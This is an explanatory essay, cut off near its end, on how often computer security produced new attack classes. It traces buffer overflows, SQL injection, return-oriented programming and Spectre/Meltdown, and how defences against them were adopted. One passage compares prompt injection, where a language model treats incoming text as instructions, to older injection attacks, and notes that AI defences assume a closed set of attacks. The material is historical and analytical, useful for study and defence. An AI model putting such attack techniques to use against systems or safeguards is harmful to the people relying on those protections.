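# How often computer security history produced genuinely new classes of attack

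## What counts as a new class of attack

Attackers usually exploit familiar kinds of mistakes in familiar ways. For example, a programmer leaves out a check that other programmers were already leaving out in the 1970s. Occasionally somebody publishes an attack that nobody had planned for, and defences that had worked for years fail to stop it. How often such attacks arrive depends heavily on what makes an attack new. Someone who counts every newly reported flaw will find tens of thousands a year, while someone who requires an attack to resemble nothing earlier may find none.

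### The terms, using a buffer overflow

A program that takes in a name or a file stores it in a stretch of memory called a buffer. If the program never checks the length and the input is too long, the excess overwrites the memory next to the buffer. This is a buffer overflow. Sometimes the overwritten memory controls what the program does next, so whoever wrote the input can influence it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI define the family, in CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), as attackers reading or writing in the wrong part of a computer's memory.

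A *vulnerability* is a flaw in one system that an attacker can use, such as a missing length check in one version of a product. An *exploit* is the input or program that uses it. A *technique* is a way of exploiting flaws that works on more than one system. One technique is to put instructions in the input and make the program run them. Another is return-oriented programming, which reuses code the program already contains. A *variant* is a new member of a known family. For example, the US standards institute, NIST, lists several "flavors" of overflow that differ in the bound the input crosses, the type of data and where the buffer is in memory. An *attack class* is the family of all techniques that break the same security assumption. Overflows break the assumption that data written to a buffer stays inside it.

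In Isosceles' *Exploit Equivalence Classes*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes describes a *primitive* as the generic action that a bug lets an attacker take, such as writing any value anywhere in memory. He describes a bug as a mismatch between what a programmer intended and what the programmer built, and an exploit as a combination of primitives. Two quite different bugs can yield the same primitive. If the platform and its protections are also the same, an exploit for one bug is good evidence that the other is exploitable too.

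Practitioners use these words loosely. When Microsoft paid its first $100,000 bounty for an exploitation technique, Moussouris (2013) wrote in *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* that a company engineer had also found "a variant of this class of attack technique", a phrase that combines three levels of classification. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the largest public list of types of flaw, uses the words in its own way. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a "variant" as a weakness tied to a particular language or technology, and a "class" as one described very abstractly. People who use the same word are therefore often counting different things.

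### Three tests of novelty

People who call an attack new generally have one of these in mind:

- *The assumption test.* The attack breaks an assumption that defenders relied on. MITRE has a word for such an assumption, "reliance": taking it for granted that some resource or behaviour has a given property.
- *The defence test.* Protections that stop older attacks do not carry over to this one.
- *The catalogue test.* Existing classifications have no place for it.

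SQL injection is a good case to test them on. Programs use SQL to query databases, and many websites used to build their queries by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. According to Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away* (2015), the first public description was possibly Jeff Forristal's, in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. Developers had assumed that text typed into a form would be treated only as text. Forristal reported that when a fellow researcher raised the matter with Microsoft, the company answered that it was "not a problem", which is strong evidence of that assumption.

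SQL injection also passes the defence test, because a program can stay within the limits of every buffer and still send an attacker's command to the database. Stopping it took a separate defence, the prepared statement, which fixes the command before any user data arrives. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements in 2004, according to CISA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024).

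By the catalogue test, though, SQL injection was not new. A 1970s study of operating systems, known as RISOS, already had a heading for "incomplete parameter validation", roughly the failure to check input, and an unchecked web form fits under it fairly easily. But that heading is broad enough to cover nearly anything, and MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009) listed "input validation" among the field's vague and heavily abused concepts.

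A new overflow in a new product already has an entry in the catalogues. One example is CVE-2025-0282, in Ivanti's remote-access product Connect Secure, which is among the six recent overflows named in CISA's overflow alert. Known defences against overflows also apply to new ones, which is why CISA and the FBI call such flaws "unforgivable". Only the assumption test is hard to apply. Ivanti's customers assumed that the product handled its input safely, and they were wrong. But every vulnerability breaks somebody's assumption in this sense, so the test is useful only if the assumption is one that the designers of many systems shared.

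The same example shows why a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available, need not involve a new kind of attack. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed incidents from the past 20 years, using 42 that the researchers collected themselves and two public databases with 380 and 892 records. It found that the novelty lay in the undisclosed vulnerability rather than in the attackers' behaviour, and that memory-corruption flaws such as overflows were used most often. This result is partly due to the selection of the data, since both public databases include only attacks on undisclosed software vulnerabilities, but it still shows that a zero-day attack can be of a familiar kind.

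An assumption can also be too broad. Bishop, in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, points out that at a high enough level of abstraction, a buffer overflow is a system executing data that it should only have stored. SQL injection fits the same description. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes prompt injection, an attack on AI language models, in similar terms, with text arriving as data and the model treating it as an instruction. If the assumption is stated as "data never turns into instructions", all three attacks fall into one class, and very little seems to have happened since the 1980s. The defence test separates them. Memory-safe programming languages, which stop a program from accessing memory outside its buffers, do not prevent SQL injection. Prepared statements do, because a database can keep command and data separate, but measurements cited in *SoK* show that widely used language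 models do not reliably keep them separate.

Used alone, the defence test counts too many attacks as new. One old protection against overflows is the canary, a known value that the compiler places beside sensitive data on the stack, a region of the program's memory. If the value changes, the program stops. A stack canary does not protect a buffer on the heap, which is a different region. The test therefore counts the heap overflow as new when the defence is canaries, but not when it is a memory-safe language, which prevents both overflows. Hawkes gives a reason to expect many such cases. A new protection in an operating system can invalidate every earlier exploit at once, and the first exploit to get past it is a real achievement, whether or not it breaks a new assumption.

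### New steps and new combinations

Attackers can build a new attack entirely from known steps. In Hawkes's Isosceles essay, a bug that corrupts memory and a bug that leaks information together let the attacker run arbitrary code. MITRE's glossary distinguishes two ways of combining weaknesses. In a "chain", one weakness creates the conditions for the next, as when an arithmetic error produces a wrong number that leads to a buffer overflow. That pairing is common enough to have its own CWE number. In a "composite", several weaknesses must be present at once. MITRE's example is symlink following, where an attacker uses a link to redirect a program to the wrong file. This attack requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing.

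Composites are harder to classify. Each part may look harmless alone, and a designer may well have relied on that, so a composite can pass the assumption test. It will usually fail the defence test, because the remedies for its parts are already known and, as MITRE notes, removing any one part eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. A new combination of old primitives is therefore normally a new technique rather than a new class. A new primitive has a better claim to found a class. SQL injection, for example, let an attacker give orders to a database with the website's own authority, whether or not the website's memory was corrupted.

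Twenty primitives can form 3.2 million different five-step sequences. Nearly all of them are useless, but a defender who lists whole attacks will keep finding new ones long after a defender who lists primitives has stopped adding entries.

### Why nobody agrees on the list

Researchers have tried to settle the classes for about fifty years. One of the best-known attempts, *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull, McDermott and colleagues, 1994), sorts 50 documented flaws in three separate ways: by how the flaw got into the system (by accident or on purpose, and if on purpose, with or without malice), by when it got in (during development, maintenance or operation), and by where it sits in the software or hardware. The scheme helps developers who want to know where mistakes arise, but it is close to useless for counting new attacks because it has a place for every possible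 flaw. Even a flaw that nobody has seen before got in somehow, at some time and in some place, and the categories for accidental flaws include one for other exploitable logic errors. The catalogue test can therefore never identify an attack as new if it relies on a classification of this type.

These schemes also sort flaws rather than attacks, and the same flaw can be classified differently depending on the point of view. Bishop classified one famous overflow under three older schemes. Under the RISOS headings, it is a failure to validate a parameter from the point of view of the program that received the input, a limit that somebody could violate from that of the sending program, and a failure of authorization from that of the operating system. Some of the answers change again at a higher level of abstraction. Bishop therefore stopped classifying whole vulnerabilities and broke them into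 "primitive conditions", each a yes-or-no property of the system. The hypothesis is that defenders who prevent these conditions also prevent vulnerabilities they do not know about. The conditions are facts about the system, whereas Hawkes's primitives are things an attacker can do, but Bishop and Hawkes both treat something smaller than a whole attack as the useful unit.

In October 2006, Brian Martin asked on the Open Source Vulnerability Database's blog how an industry more than twenty years old could have no commonly accepted list of vulnerability classes. His post, *Insert a classy pun*, went through four candidates. One was too detailed, one covered only the web, and one was lacking or soon would be. CWE, then very young, looked like the best of them. Martin was complaining because people had claimed three new classes in less than a year. Stefan Esser had mentioned one in an advisory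 about PHP web applications. Window Snyder, a former Microsoft security strategist, had said that the company found and removed two that nobody outside had discovered. Martin could find no details of any of the three.

Claims like these can make a count too low or too high. If Microsoft's two classes were real and stayed secret, the public record is missing them, and any rate drawn from it is too low. But they may have been old classes under new names, in which case anyone who takes announcements at face value will get a rate that is too high. The second problem remains. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*, Kettle collected nominations for a yearly community vote, including a paper with "A New Class of Web Attack" in its title.

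CVE North Stars' *Vulnerability Classes* quotes a textbook's description of a vulnerability class as "a mental device to conceptualize software flaws". That seems right. Counting classes is still worthwhile, but a count is only as good as the definition behind it.

### A working definition

From here on, an attack starts a new class when it breaks an assumption that the designers of many systems shared, and when the defences then in use against known classes do not work against it. The new overflow in Connect Secure does not meet the second condition, the heap overflow does not meet the first, and SQL injection in 1998 meets both. The defence also determines how broadly to state the assumption. A memory-safe language guarantees that data stays inside its buffer, and a prepared statement guarantees that input never becomes part of the command, so these are two assumptions and two classes.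 Damianakis and Psounis similarly tie each of their classes of prompt injection to the property of the model that it exploits and to the defence that targets it. The definition leaves a grey area for attacks, such as return-oriented programming, that defeat every defence in actual use but that a known, little-adopted defence would have stopped.

One can then count novelty at three levels of detail: variants, techniques and classes. A publication may introduce a new technique without introducing a new class. Kettle's yearly vote covers techniques, meaning methods that researchers can reuse on different systems. Refinements of known classes are eligible, but individual vulnerabilities are discouraged because they age poorly.

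Microsoft makes similar distinctions in its bounties, paying more for new kinds of attack than for new examples of known ones. In 2018 it opened a bounty for flaws in speculative execution, the way processors work ahead on guesses. *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch* (Misner, 2018) offered up to $250,000 for a new category of attack, up to $200,000 for a way past the existing protections, and up to $25,000 for another instance of a known flaw. A longer-running programme, described in Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms*, pays up to $100,000 for a "fundamental advancement" that gets past current protections universally, and up to $15,000 for a bypass that depends on a mistake in how one of them was implemented. A method counts as novel in that programme only if it is unknown to Microsoft and absent from earlier published work. Moussouris explained that Microsoft pays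 more for new techniques because knowing about them lets a company build defences against whole classes of attack instead of fixing a single bug, so the prices do not directly measure rarity.

A *closed set* is a list of attack classes or primitives that the designers of a defence treat as complete. Completeness is an old ideal in this field. *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors* lists covering all the possibilities as one property of a satisfactory taxonomy. A taxonomy can easily do this by including an "other" category, but nobody can build a defence against attacks specified only as "other".

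In practice, some defences for AI systems assume a closed set of attacks, because their designers train and test them on known kinds of attack and then rely on them against any attack. Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six classes a falsifiable hypothesis, "not a closed guarantee". Computer security has a longer record of how often such hypotheses fail.

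## Return-oriented programming

In the early 2000s, makers of operating systems and processors built a widely used protection on the hypothesis that attackers who cannot run their own code cannot make a program do whatever they like. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that they can. The case is unusually well documented, partly because Shacham and three colleagues later described in detail who had come close to this finding before them.

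### Writable or executable, but not both

An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to the attacker. Attackers often divert the program by overwriting a *return address*, the address on the stack where the program should resume when the current function ends. In the traditional attack, the input that caused the overflow also carried the attacker's own instructions, and the altered return address pointed to them.

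W⊕X (read "W xor X") makes those instructions useless by allowing a stretch of memory to be writable or executable, but never both. A program has to write its input somewhere, so injected instructions end up in writable memory, where the processor will not execute them. A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote an early, partial version, a Linux patch that covered only the stack, and posted an improved one in April 1997 under the title *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*. The PaX project later applied the rule to all of a program's memory on Linux. OpenBSD and Windows XP Service Pack 2 adopted similar protections, and AMD and Intel added a processor feature that made the rule easier to enforce.

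W⊕X keeps injected code from running, but it is wrong to assume that an attacker who cannot add code cannot compute freely. The talk *Return-oriented Programming* (2008), by Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, described this assumption as confusing bad code with bad behaviour. It also listed other systems at risk, including the Xbox, which runs only signed code, and Tripwire, which checks files against stored fingerprints. A program can pass all of these checks and still do what an attacker wants if the attacker can rearrange the order in which the program's existing code runs.

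### What Shacham showed

Defenders already knew that a *return-to-libc* attack could get around W⊕X. In this attack, the attacker diverts the program to a function in the standard C library, libc, instead of to injected instructions. Nearly every Unix program loads libc, so much useful code is already in memory and marked executable.

According to Shacham, defenders thought this was a poor substitute for code injection, for two reasons. The attacker could call one function after another, but without loops or decisions that depend on earlier results. The attacker was also limited to the functions in the library, so its maintainers might be able to help by removing the most dangerous ones.

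Shacham removed both limits by using much smaller pieces of existing code, often only two or three instructions long, each ending in a return instruction. A return takes the next address from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack also controls which piece runs next. Shacham used the term *gadget* for a group of pieces that does one small job, such as adding two numbers or choosing between two paths, and called the whole method *return-oriented programming*.

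Many of the fragments are accidents. Shacham compares the code of x86 processors, the family found in most PCs, to English written without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts at the wrong letter of "the address" can find the word "head". In the same way, a processor that starts in the middle of an instruction may read a different, valid instruction. No compiler put these fragments there on purpose, so removing functions from the library does not get rid of them.

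Shacham described the result as "every bit as powerful as code injection", referring to what the attacker can compute. The gadgets are *Turing-complete*, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can, including loops and decisions. To demonstrate this, Buchanan and colleagues built a compiler that turned a small sorting program into 152 gadgets, which sorted ten numbers without any injected code. The claim does not mean that the attack is as easy as injecting code. The attacker still needs a vulnerability that gives control of the stack, and usually has to know where the fragments are in memory.

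It was also unclear at first how general the result was. Shacham had used one version of one library on one type of processor, and conjectured that any large enough body of x86 code would work. The attack seemed to depend heavily on the accidental fragments, which some processors do not have because their instructions are all the same length and start at fixed positions. About a year later, in 2008, the group repeated the attack on one of these processors, Sun's SPARC, using the ends of ordinary functions instead. Other researchers had extended it to PowerPC and ARM processors by 2010.

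### Ten years of precursors

The following history comes from the 2007 paper, the 2008 talk, and the section "What Is Not Our Contribution" in the group's later full paper, *Return-Oriented Programming* by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues.

| Year | Who | What the work added |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Solar Designer | Return-to-libc: existing functions take the place of injected code |
| 1997 | Newsham | Short pieces of existing code used alongside library functions |
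| 1999 | dark spyrit | "Register springs": short, unintended pieces of existing code that start the attacker's injected code |
| 1999 | McDonald | Several library functions called in a chain, on SPARC |
| 2000–2001 | Newsham, then Nergal | The same kind of chaining on x86 |
| 2000–2001 | Gera | Loops, though without a condition for stopping |
| 2005 | Krahmer | "Borrowed code chunks": an automated search for short pieces of code to chain together |

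The earliest precursor came from Solar Designer, who also wrote the defence it bypassed. On 6 June 1997, in *Non-executable stack patch*, Solar Designer told the Linux kernel mailing list that return-to-libc was probably the best way round the patch, and that the patch was "by no means a complete solution". On 10 August, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* provided a working demonstration and a revised patch that made the attack much harder. The demonstration therefore came about two months after the first description, or slightly more if somebody had raised the idea on the list before June. By January 1998, *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch* had described at least two more general ways round the part of the patch that protected the stack.

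Krahmer's work came closest to the 2007 result, though the group's two papers describe it differently. The 2007 paper stresses that Krahmer's attacks still ran straight-line code and relied on particular library functions. The later paper credits Krahmer as the first to use short instruction sequences exclusively. By 2005, other people had published almost every ingredient of return-oriented programming, but nobody had shown that the ingredients could be combined into a complete programming language.

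### A generalisation or a new class?

The best case against calling return-oriented programming a new class of attack comes from the researchers who would be credited with it. Roemer and colleagues describe it as a "generalization and refinement" of return-to-libc that gives the attacker more power while assuming less about the target. They also concede that on most computers the extra power makes no practical difference. Ordinary operating systems let a program change the permissions on its own memory. An attacker can therefore reuse a little existing code to lift the protection against running injected code, then run that code as before, as McDonald had shown in 1999. The reused code does not need loops or decisions, because the injected code can supply them.

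The ability to perform any computation without injecting code matters only where nobody can change the memory permissions. Roemer and colleagues name two such platforms, the iPhone and the Sequoia AVC Advantage voting machine, and researchers had attacked both with return-oriented programming by 2010. For other platforms, they credit Solar Designer, Newsham, McDonald, Gera, Nergal and Krahmer with code reuse, rather than themselves.

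The case for calling return-oriented programming a new class is that Shacham removed the supposed limit on return-to-libc attacks. If those attacks had been as weak as people thought, W⊕X would have permanently weakened attackers, even on systems where they could not switch it off. Shacham showed instead that keeping out malicious code is insufficient in principle. This is more general than any conclusion from earlier work, and it fits a theory that treats exploits as programs for an unintended machine.

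The sources differ on how much defenders counted on the limit. In 2007 Shacham stated as a fact that they considered return-to-libc the weaker attack. The later paper gives three possible answers, each introduced with "perhaps", and one of them is simply that W⊕X would make successful attacks harder. Solar Designer had defended the 1997 patch in much the same way, arguing that return-to-libc required the attacker to know the exact version of the library and that an attacker who guessed wrong might not get another try. Shacham's 2007 work would not have refuted this reasoning, since a protection can be worth having even if some attackers can get past it. But Roemer and colleagues call the stronger belief, that keeping out malicious code is enough, "flawed, but pervasive", and the number of protections built on it suggests that they are right.

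### Variants and defences after 2007

Some of the first defences looked for telltale uses of the return instruction or removed it from programs. In 2010 Checkoway and colleagues defeated them with a variant that uses no return instructions. Jump-oriented and call-oriented programming link pieces of existing code through jumps and calls instead. Each of these variants defeated some defence, but they all break the same assumption as the original, so they are not new classes under the working definition.

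*Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) was already in wide use when Roemer and colleagues wrote. It loads code at a different place in memory each time, so attackers do not know where to find it. It works equally well against injected and reused code, as long as attackers cannot guess or learn the addresses. But the deployed versions shifted each library as a single block, so one leaked address could reveal the position of everything else in that library. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, still list ASLR among the standard protections, and note that attackers can bypass all of them.

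*Control-flow integrity* (CFI) targets the attacker's other task, diverting the program. While the program runs, CFI checks that calls, jumps and returns go only where the program's logic allows. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) explains that even after memory corruption, each call can lead only to the start of a compatible function. Martín Abadi and colleagues published the first practical scheme in 2005, and notes from the PaX project had mentioned the idea in 2003, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Forward-edges control-flow integrity*. A defence that could in principle stop return-oriented programming was therefore in print two years before the attack, but hardly anybody was using it.

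A *shadow stack* is the part of this defence aimed most directly at return-oriented programming. The processor keeps a second copy of each return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write to. When a function ends, the processor compares the two copies and raises an exception if they differ. Intel's version is part of Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), which also includes indirect branch tracking to restrict where jumps and calls may land. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes a comparable pair of features in Arm processors. One of them attaches a cryptographic code to each return address so that the processor can detect tampering.

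These protections reached users slowly and unevenly. In 2015, Microsoft added a form of CFI to Windows that covers calls, and Android began to use one for some applications in 2017. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Apple made signed return addresses the default on iPhones with its A12 chip in 2018, and Windows 10 supported Intel's shadow stack by March 2020. Linux gained shadow stacks for ordinary programs in October 2023, according to the timeline in Tharwani's *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux* (2026).

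### The state of the defences in 2025 and 2026

The best measurement of CFI coverage is *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (2024), which examined over 77,000 files from 33 Android system images by seven vendors. Depending on the type of CFI, up to 94% of the programs and 93% of the libraries had no protection. Every program also depended on at least one unprotected library, which gives an attacker a way in even when the program itself is protected. Coverage on Android was stagnating, whereas on Windows only 2.63% of files lacked protection. However, *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024), which studied Android and two Linux distributions, found that adoption was increasing overall.

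It is hard to establish whether the shadow stack is on in Linux. *Crashes with Consequences* (Michely, 2026) reports that Marcos Bajo of CISPA, a German research centre, said in May 2026 that CET was on by default in both Windows and Linux and protected every program on a user's computer. A year earlier, *How to enable Intel CET* (h3xduck, 2025) had said much the same "in broad terms", but warned that people who test their own systems may find it off.

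The records of Fedora, a major Linux distribution, support the warning. Fedora has compiled most of its software with the necessary markings since 2018, but the standard library that Linux programs load leaves the shadow stack off. Fedora Project's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) proposed turning it on in Fedora 45. Members of the steering committee objected that this could break Nvidia's graphics drivers and many Python packages. On 28 July the committee approved the change by eight votes to none, but only for Fedora 46 and only if both problems are fixed first, according to its public ticket, amoloney's *Change* (2026). Version 45 was released on 4 November (Fedora Project, 2026), and version 46 is due in 2027, according to Fikar's *Shadow Stack bude až ve Fedoře 46*. Indirect branch tracking is further behind. In May 2026, Patel's *Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking* was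 still proposing the code that would let ordinary Linux programs use it.

Where the defences are on, they stop some attacks but not all. Houy and colleagues took four serious vulnerabilities, compiled the affected software with and without CFI for calls, and tried public exploits against each version. CFI blocked two of the four. It can detect only attacks that change the program's control flow, and an attacker can also do harm by changing data.

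Mhassni's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Intel, 2026) describes a test closer to Shacham's attack. The exploit, which the security firm Calif had produced with an AI model, used return-oriented programming against the FreeBSD operating system. It worked with CET off and failed with CET on. Intel sells the protection and had to write experimental patches for FreeBSD to run the test, so the result is stronger evidence about the mechanism than about the systems people use today.

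Attackers can also look for gaps in the protection. *Crashing Through Defenses* (Bajo, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presented a variant that bypasses CET on Linux. It exploits the way Linux notifies a program that it has crashed, a mechanism that crosses the boundary between programs and the operating system's core. The attack depended on 12 previously unknown weaknesses, and the researchers have developed patches with the Linux security team. Members of the same CISPA research team have also built an extra layer of protection on top of CET, because CET still allows jumps from one library into another.

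### How long each step took

It took a little over ten years to get from the first precursor to the general result, counting from Solar Designer's message of June 1997 to Shacham's conference paper of October 2007. The second interval, from that result to a widely deployed defence, depends on what counts as a defence:

- Eight years, for the checks on calls that Microsoft added to Windows in 2015. These do not protect return addresses.
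- Eleven years, for signed return addresses on iPhones in 2018.
- Thirteen years, for the hardware shadow stack on Windows in 2020.
- About twenty years, for a shadow stack that is on by default in Fedora, if version 46 arrives on schedule.

Compatibility problems explain a good deal of the second interval, which began when the idea of CFI was already in print and so was not due to ignorance. Houy and colleagues report that CFI can break working programs, often because old code departs from the language standard in ways that never mattered before. Fedora's committee delayed the shadow stack for a similar reason.

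### The verdict under each test

Return-oriented programming passes the assumption test. The makers of several major operating systems, and of the processors they ran on, had adopted a protection that was much less useful if attackers could compute freely without adding code. Some of them may have wanted only to make attacks harder, but it was common to believe that attackers had to add code to compute freely, and Shacham showed that this was false.

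Whether return-oriented programming passes the defence test depends on which older attack it is compared with. It is new compared with code injection, because W⊕X stops code injection but not return-oriented programming. It mostly fails the test when compared with return-to-libc, which W⊕X had not stopped either. ASLR and CFI apply to both attacks. The main defence that stops return-to-libc but not return-oriented programming is the removal of dangerous library functions, which Shacham discusses as something defenders might do rather than as common practice.

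Return-oriented programming fails the catalogue test. The flaw that lets the attacker in is still an overflow or something similar, so a list of flaws needs no new entry. A list of attacks would already have included return-to-libc, which also reuses existing code, and many researchers have since extended the name "return-oriented programming" to all such attacks.

The working definition requires a widely shared assumption and a failure of the defences in use, but in this case the two occurred at different times. In 1997 return-to-libc got past the non-executable stack, but few systems had one. By 2007 the assumption was widely shared, but attackers had been getting past W⊕X for years. It is therefore most sensible to count a single new class, code reuse, dated to 1997, with return-oriented programming as its most powerful technique. Someone who gives more weight to the assumption could reasonably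 date the class to 2007, but should still count it only once.

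## Speculative execution attacks

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that let one program read memory belonging to another program or to the operating system. Both exploit a way of speeding up processors that mass-market computers had used since the 1990s, and neither needs a bug in the software it targets. Several teams found these attacks within months of each other, unlike code reuse, which had developed in public for ten years before one researcher generalised it.

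### Working ahead on a guess

Programs constantly make decisions that depend on a value in memory, which may take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive. Instead of waiting, a modern processor predicts the outcome, usually from how similar decisions went before, and continues along the predicted path. This is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction is right, the processor has saved time. If it is wrong, the processor restores its earlier state and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) says people had assumed that such errors had no security implications because the processor undid them.

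When the processor undoes a wrong guess, the data it fetched stays in its caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back but leaves footprints in the mud.

Engineers distinguish a processor's *architecture*, the behaviour that programs can rely on, from its *microarchitecture*, the way a particular chip produces that behaviour. Caches and predictions belong to the microarchitecture. Designers assumed that a processor with a correct architecture was secure, whatever its microarchitecture did. Intel (2018) maintained that a processor could be susceptible to the attacks and still be working within its specification. Intel had an interest in defending its products, but its statement is also good evidence of the assumption. The chips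 met their specification, which did not cover the traces that speculative execution left in the microarchitecture.

### Side channels

A *side channel* is an unintended by-product of a system's work that reveals something about the system. *Transient-Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Gruss, 2020) gives the example of a lit window at night, which suggests that somebody is home. Intelligence services used side channels long before computer scientists studied them. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) reports that British agents bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956. The machine's clicks revealed enough about its daily settings for the British to break the cipher.

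In a *covert channel*, which Butler Lampson defined in 1973, the sender cooperates. Two programs that are not allowed to communicate can signal each other through something they share, for example by keeping it busy or leaving it idle. According to a recollection of the early operating system Multics on the Multicians website, "any dynamically shared resource is a channel."

Caches can serve as either kind of channel. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) reports that a value takes about 5 clock cycles to load from the nearest cache and typically about 200 from main memory. A program can therefore infer what another program has been doing by timing its own loads. Gruss points out that this normally yields only metadata, such as which address the victim used, and the attacker has to deduce the secret from it. Developers of cryptographic software responded by writing code whose timing does not depend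 on the secret key.

### How the two attacks broke the assumption

In a Spectre attack, the attacker first gives the processor a misleading history so that it predicts wrongly while running the victim's code. The victim's code then briefly does something it would never do in a correct run, such as reading past the end of a list. The secret it reads affects what ends up in the cache. The processor discards the work but not the change to the cache, so the attacker can recover the secret by timing memory accesses. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on processors from Intel, AMD and two makers of ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program, which any web page can contain, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

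Unlike Spectre, Meltdown does not need a wrong prediction. A program that tries to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, gets an error, but affected processors briefly continue with the forbidden value before the error takes effect. Gruss and the other discoverers therefore coined the term *transient execution* to cover both attacks. In Gruss's view, Meltdown was more dangerous than Spectre but easier to fix. It affected fewer processors, and Randal notes that AMD's were never vulnerable to its first variants.

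Kocher and colleagues list the protections that Spectre undermined, including the separation between programs, the containers that cloud companies use to keep customers apart, and existing defenses against cache timing attacks. The designers of these protections had all reasoned about the instructions a program was supposed to execute.

### What earlier work foresaw

Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, offered a method for constructing every channel in a computer system that has the characteristics of a timing channel. The method was general enough to cover caches, but Wray studied covert channels rather than secrets leaking from an unwilling victim, and mass-market processors did not yet execute instructions speculatively.

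In *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) looked for properties of Intel's processor family that could cause problems in secure systems, and discussed why hardware protection received so much less scrutiny than software. They also warned that programs could detect what was in a cache from timing alone, and that preventing this could make caches considerably less efficient. Spectre and Meltdown would later use this timing channel to get secrets out, but Sibert, Porras and Lindell had not identified the flaw that puts secrets into the channel.

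In 2005, Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* showed that when two programs share a processor's caches, one can steal the other's cryptographic keys. Randal also credits Percival with naming the "essential constituents" of the later attacks by exploring the risks of combining speculative execution with shared caches and several other features. That credit is fair, but naming the constituents falls well short of recognizing that an attacker can steer the speculation.

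Gruss points to plots in two earlier publications on cache attacks that clearly show speculative execution changing the contents of the cache. The attackers in those experiments did not control the speculation, so it only added noise to their measurements. In December 2016, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the state of the branch predictor, the component that Spectre misleads.

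Gruss and Anders Fogh, a German security consultant, came closest to discovering Meltdown before 2017. They had found that a processor did more work than it should when a program asked it to fetch kernel data in advance. At the Black Hat conference they discussed trying an ordinary read of kernel memory instead, which is the basis of Meltdown. Gruss argued that it could not work, because students in his operating systems class and programmers everywhere accessed kernel memory by accident all the time, and somebody would have noticed. He and Fogh gave priority to other research. Intel had asked about their original finding, failed to reproduce part of it, and did not pursue it.

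Fogh tried the read anyway and published a negative result on 28 July 2017, having got no kernel data out of the test machine. But Fogh also reported that speculative work leaves measurable traces after the processor discards it, and that speculation continues past the boundary between programs and the kernel. "I do feel like I opened a Pandora's box," Fogh wrote. According to Gruss, the same code would have worked unchanged on certain other machines. Fogh's is the only one of these precursors that describes the attack itself, and by the time it was published another researcher had already reported a working version to Intel.

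### Several teams, one year

Gruss's account gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Fogh gets a first demonstration of speculative leakage working; Paul Kocher begins experiments at about the same time |
| May and June 2017 | Jann Horn, at Google's Project Zero, discovers Spectre and then Meltdown |
| July 2017 | Fogh publishes the negative result |
| 4 December 2017 | Gruss's team in Graz, Austria, reports Meltdown to Intel; researchers at Cyberus Technology find it at about the same time |
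| 2 January 2018 | *The Register* publishes an article based partly on a leaked draft |
| 3 January 2018 | Outside researchers reproduce the attacks within hours, and the companies end their embargo six days early |

A fix for Meltdown existed before any of these researchers had shown that the attack worked. Gruss (2017) posted a patch called KAISER to the Linux kernel mailing list on 4 May 2017. The patch was meant to stop attackers from learning where the kernel was in memory, and it removed almost all of the kernel from the memory map that ordinary programs use. Horn recommended it against Meltdown, and most operating system makers adopted some version of it.

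Meltdown went unnoticed for two decades, and then several teams found it at about the same time. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) compares processor research to mapping an unknown country. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see much the same frontier. By the end of 2016, other discoveries surrounded Meltdown, and Fogh calls the bug "ripe" by then. In a set of slides, Gruss, Lipp and Schwarz count four independent teams within six months and call the collision "nearly inevitable". They say the tools to detect the flaw dated only from 2014, and few people had been interested in this kind of attack before.

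Some of this is hindsight. Gruss had called the effect improbable in 2016, and Fogh admits that most researchers did not believe in it. The teams were also connected. Fogh pitched the idea to Gruss's group in March 2017, and Horn had read that group's work. Their discoveries were independent in that nobody copied the finding, but they had started from the same place, which fits Fogh's explanation well. The events of 3 January are better evidence than anyone's recollection, because once researchers knew roughly where to look, they needed only hours to find the effect.

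### Random arrivals or bursts

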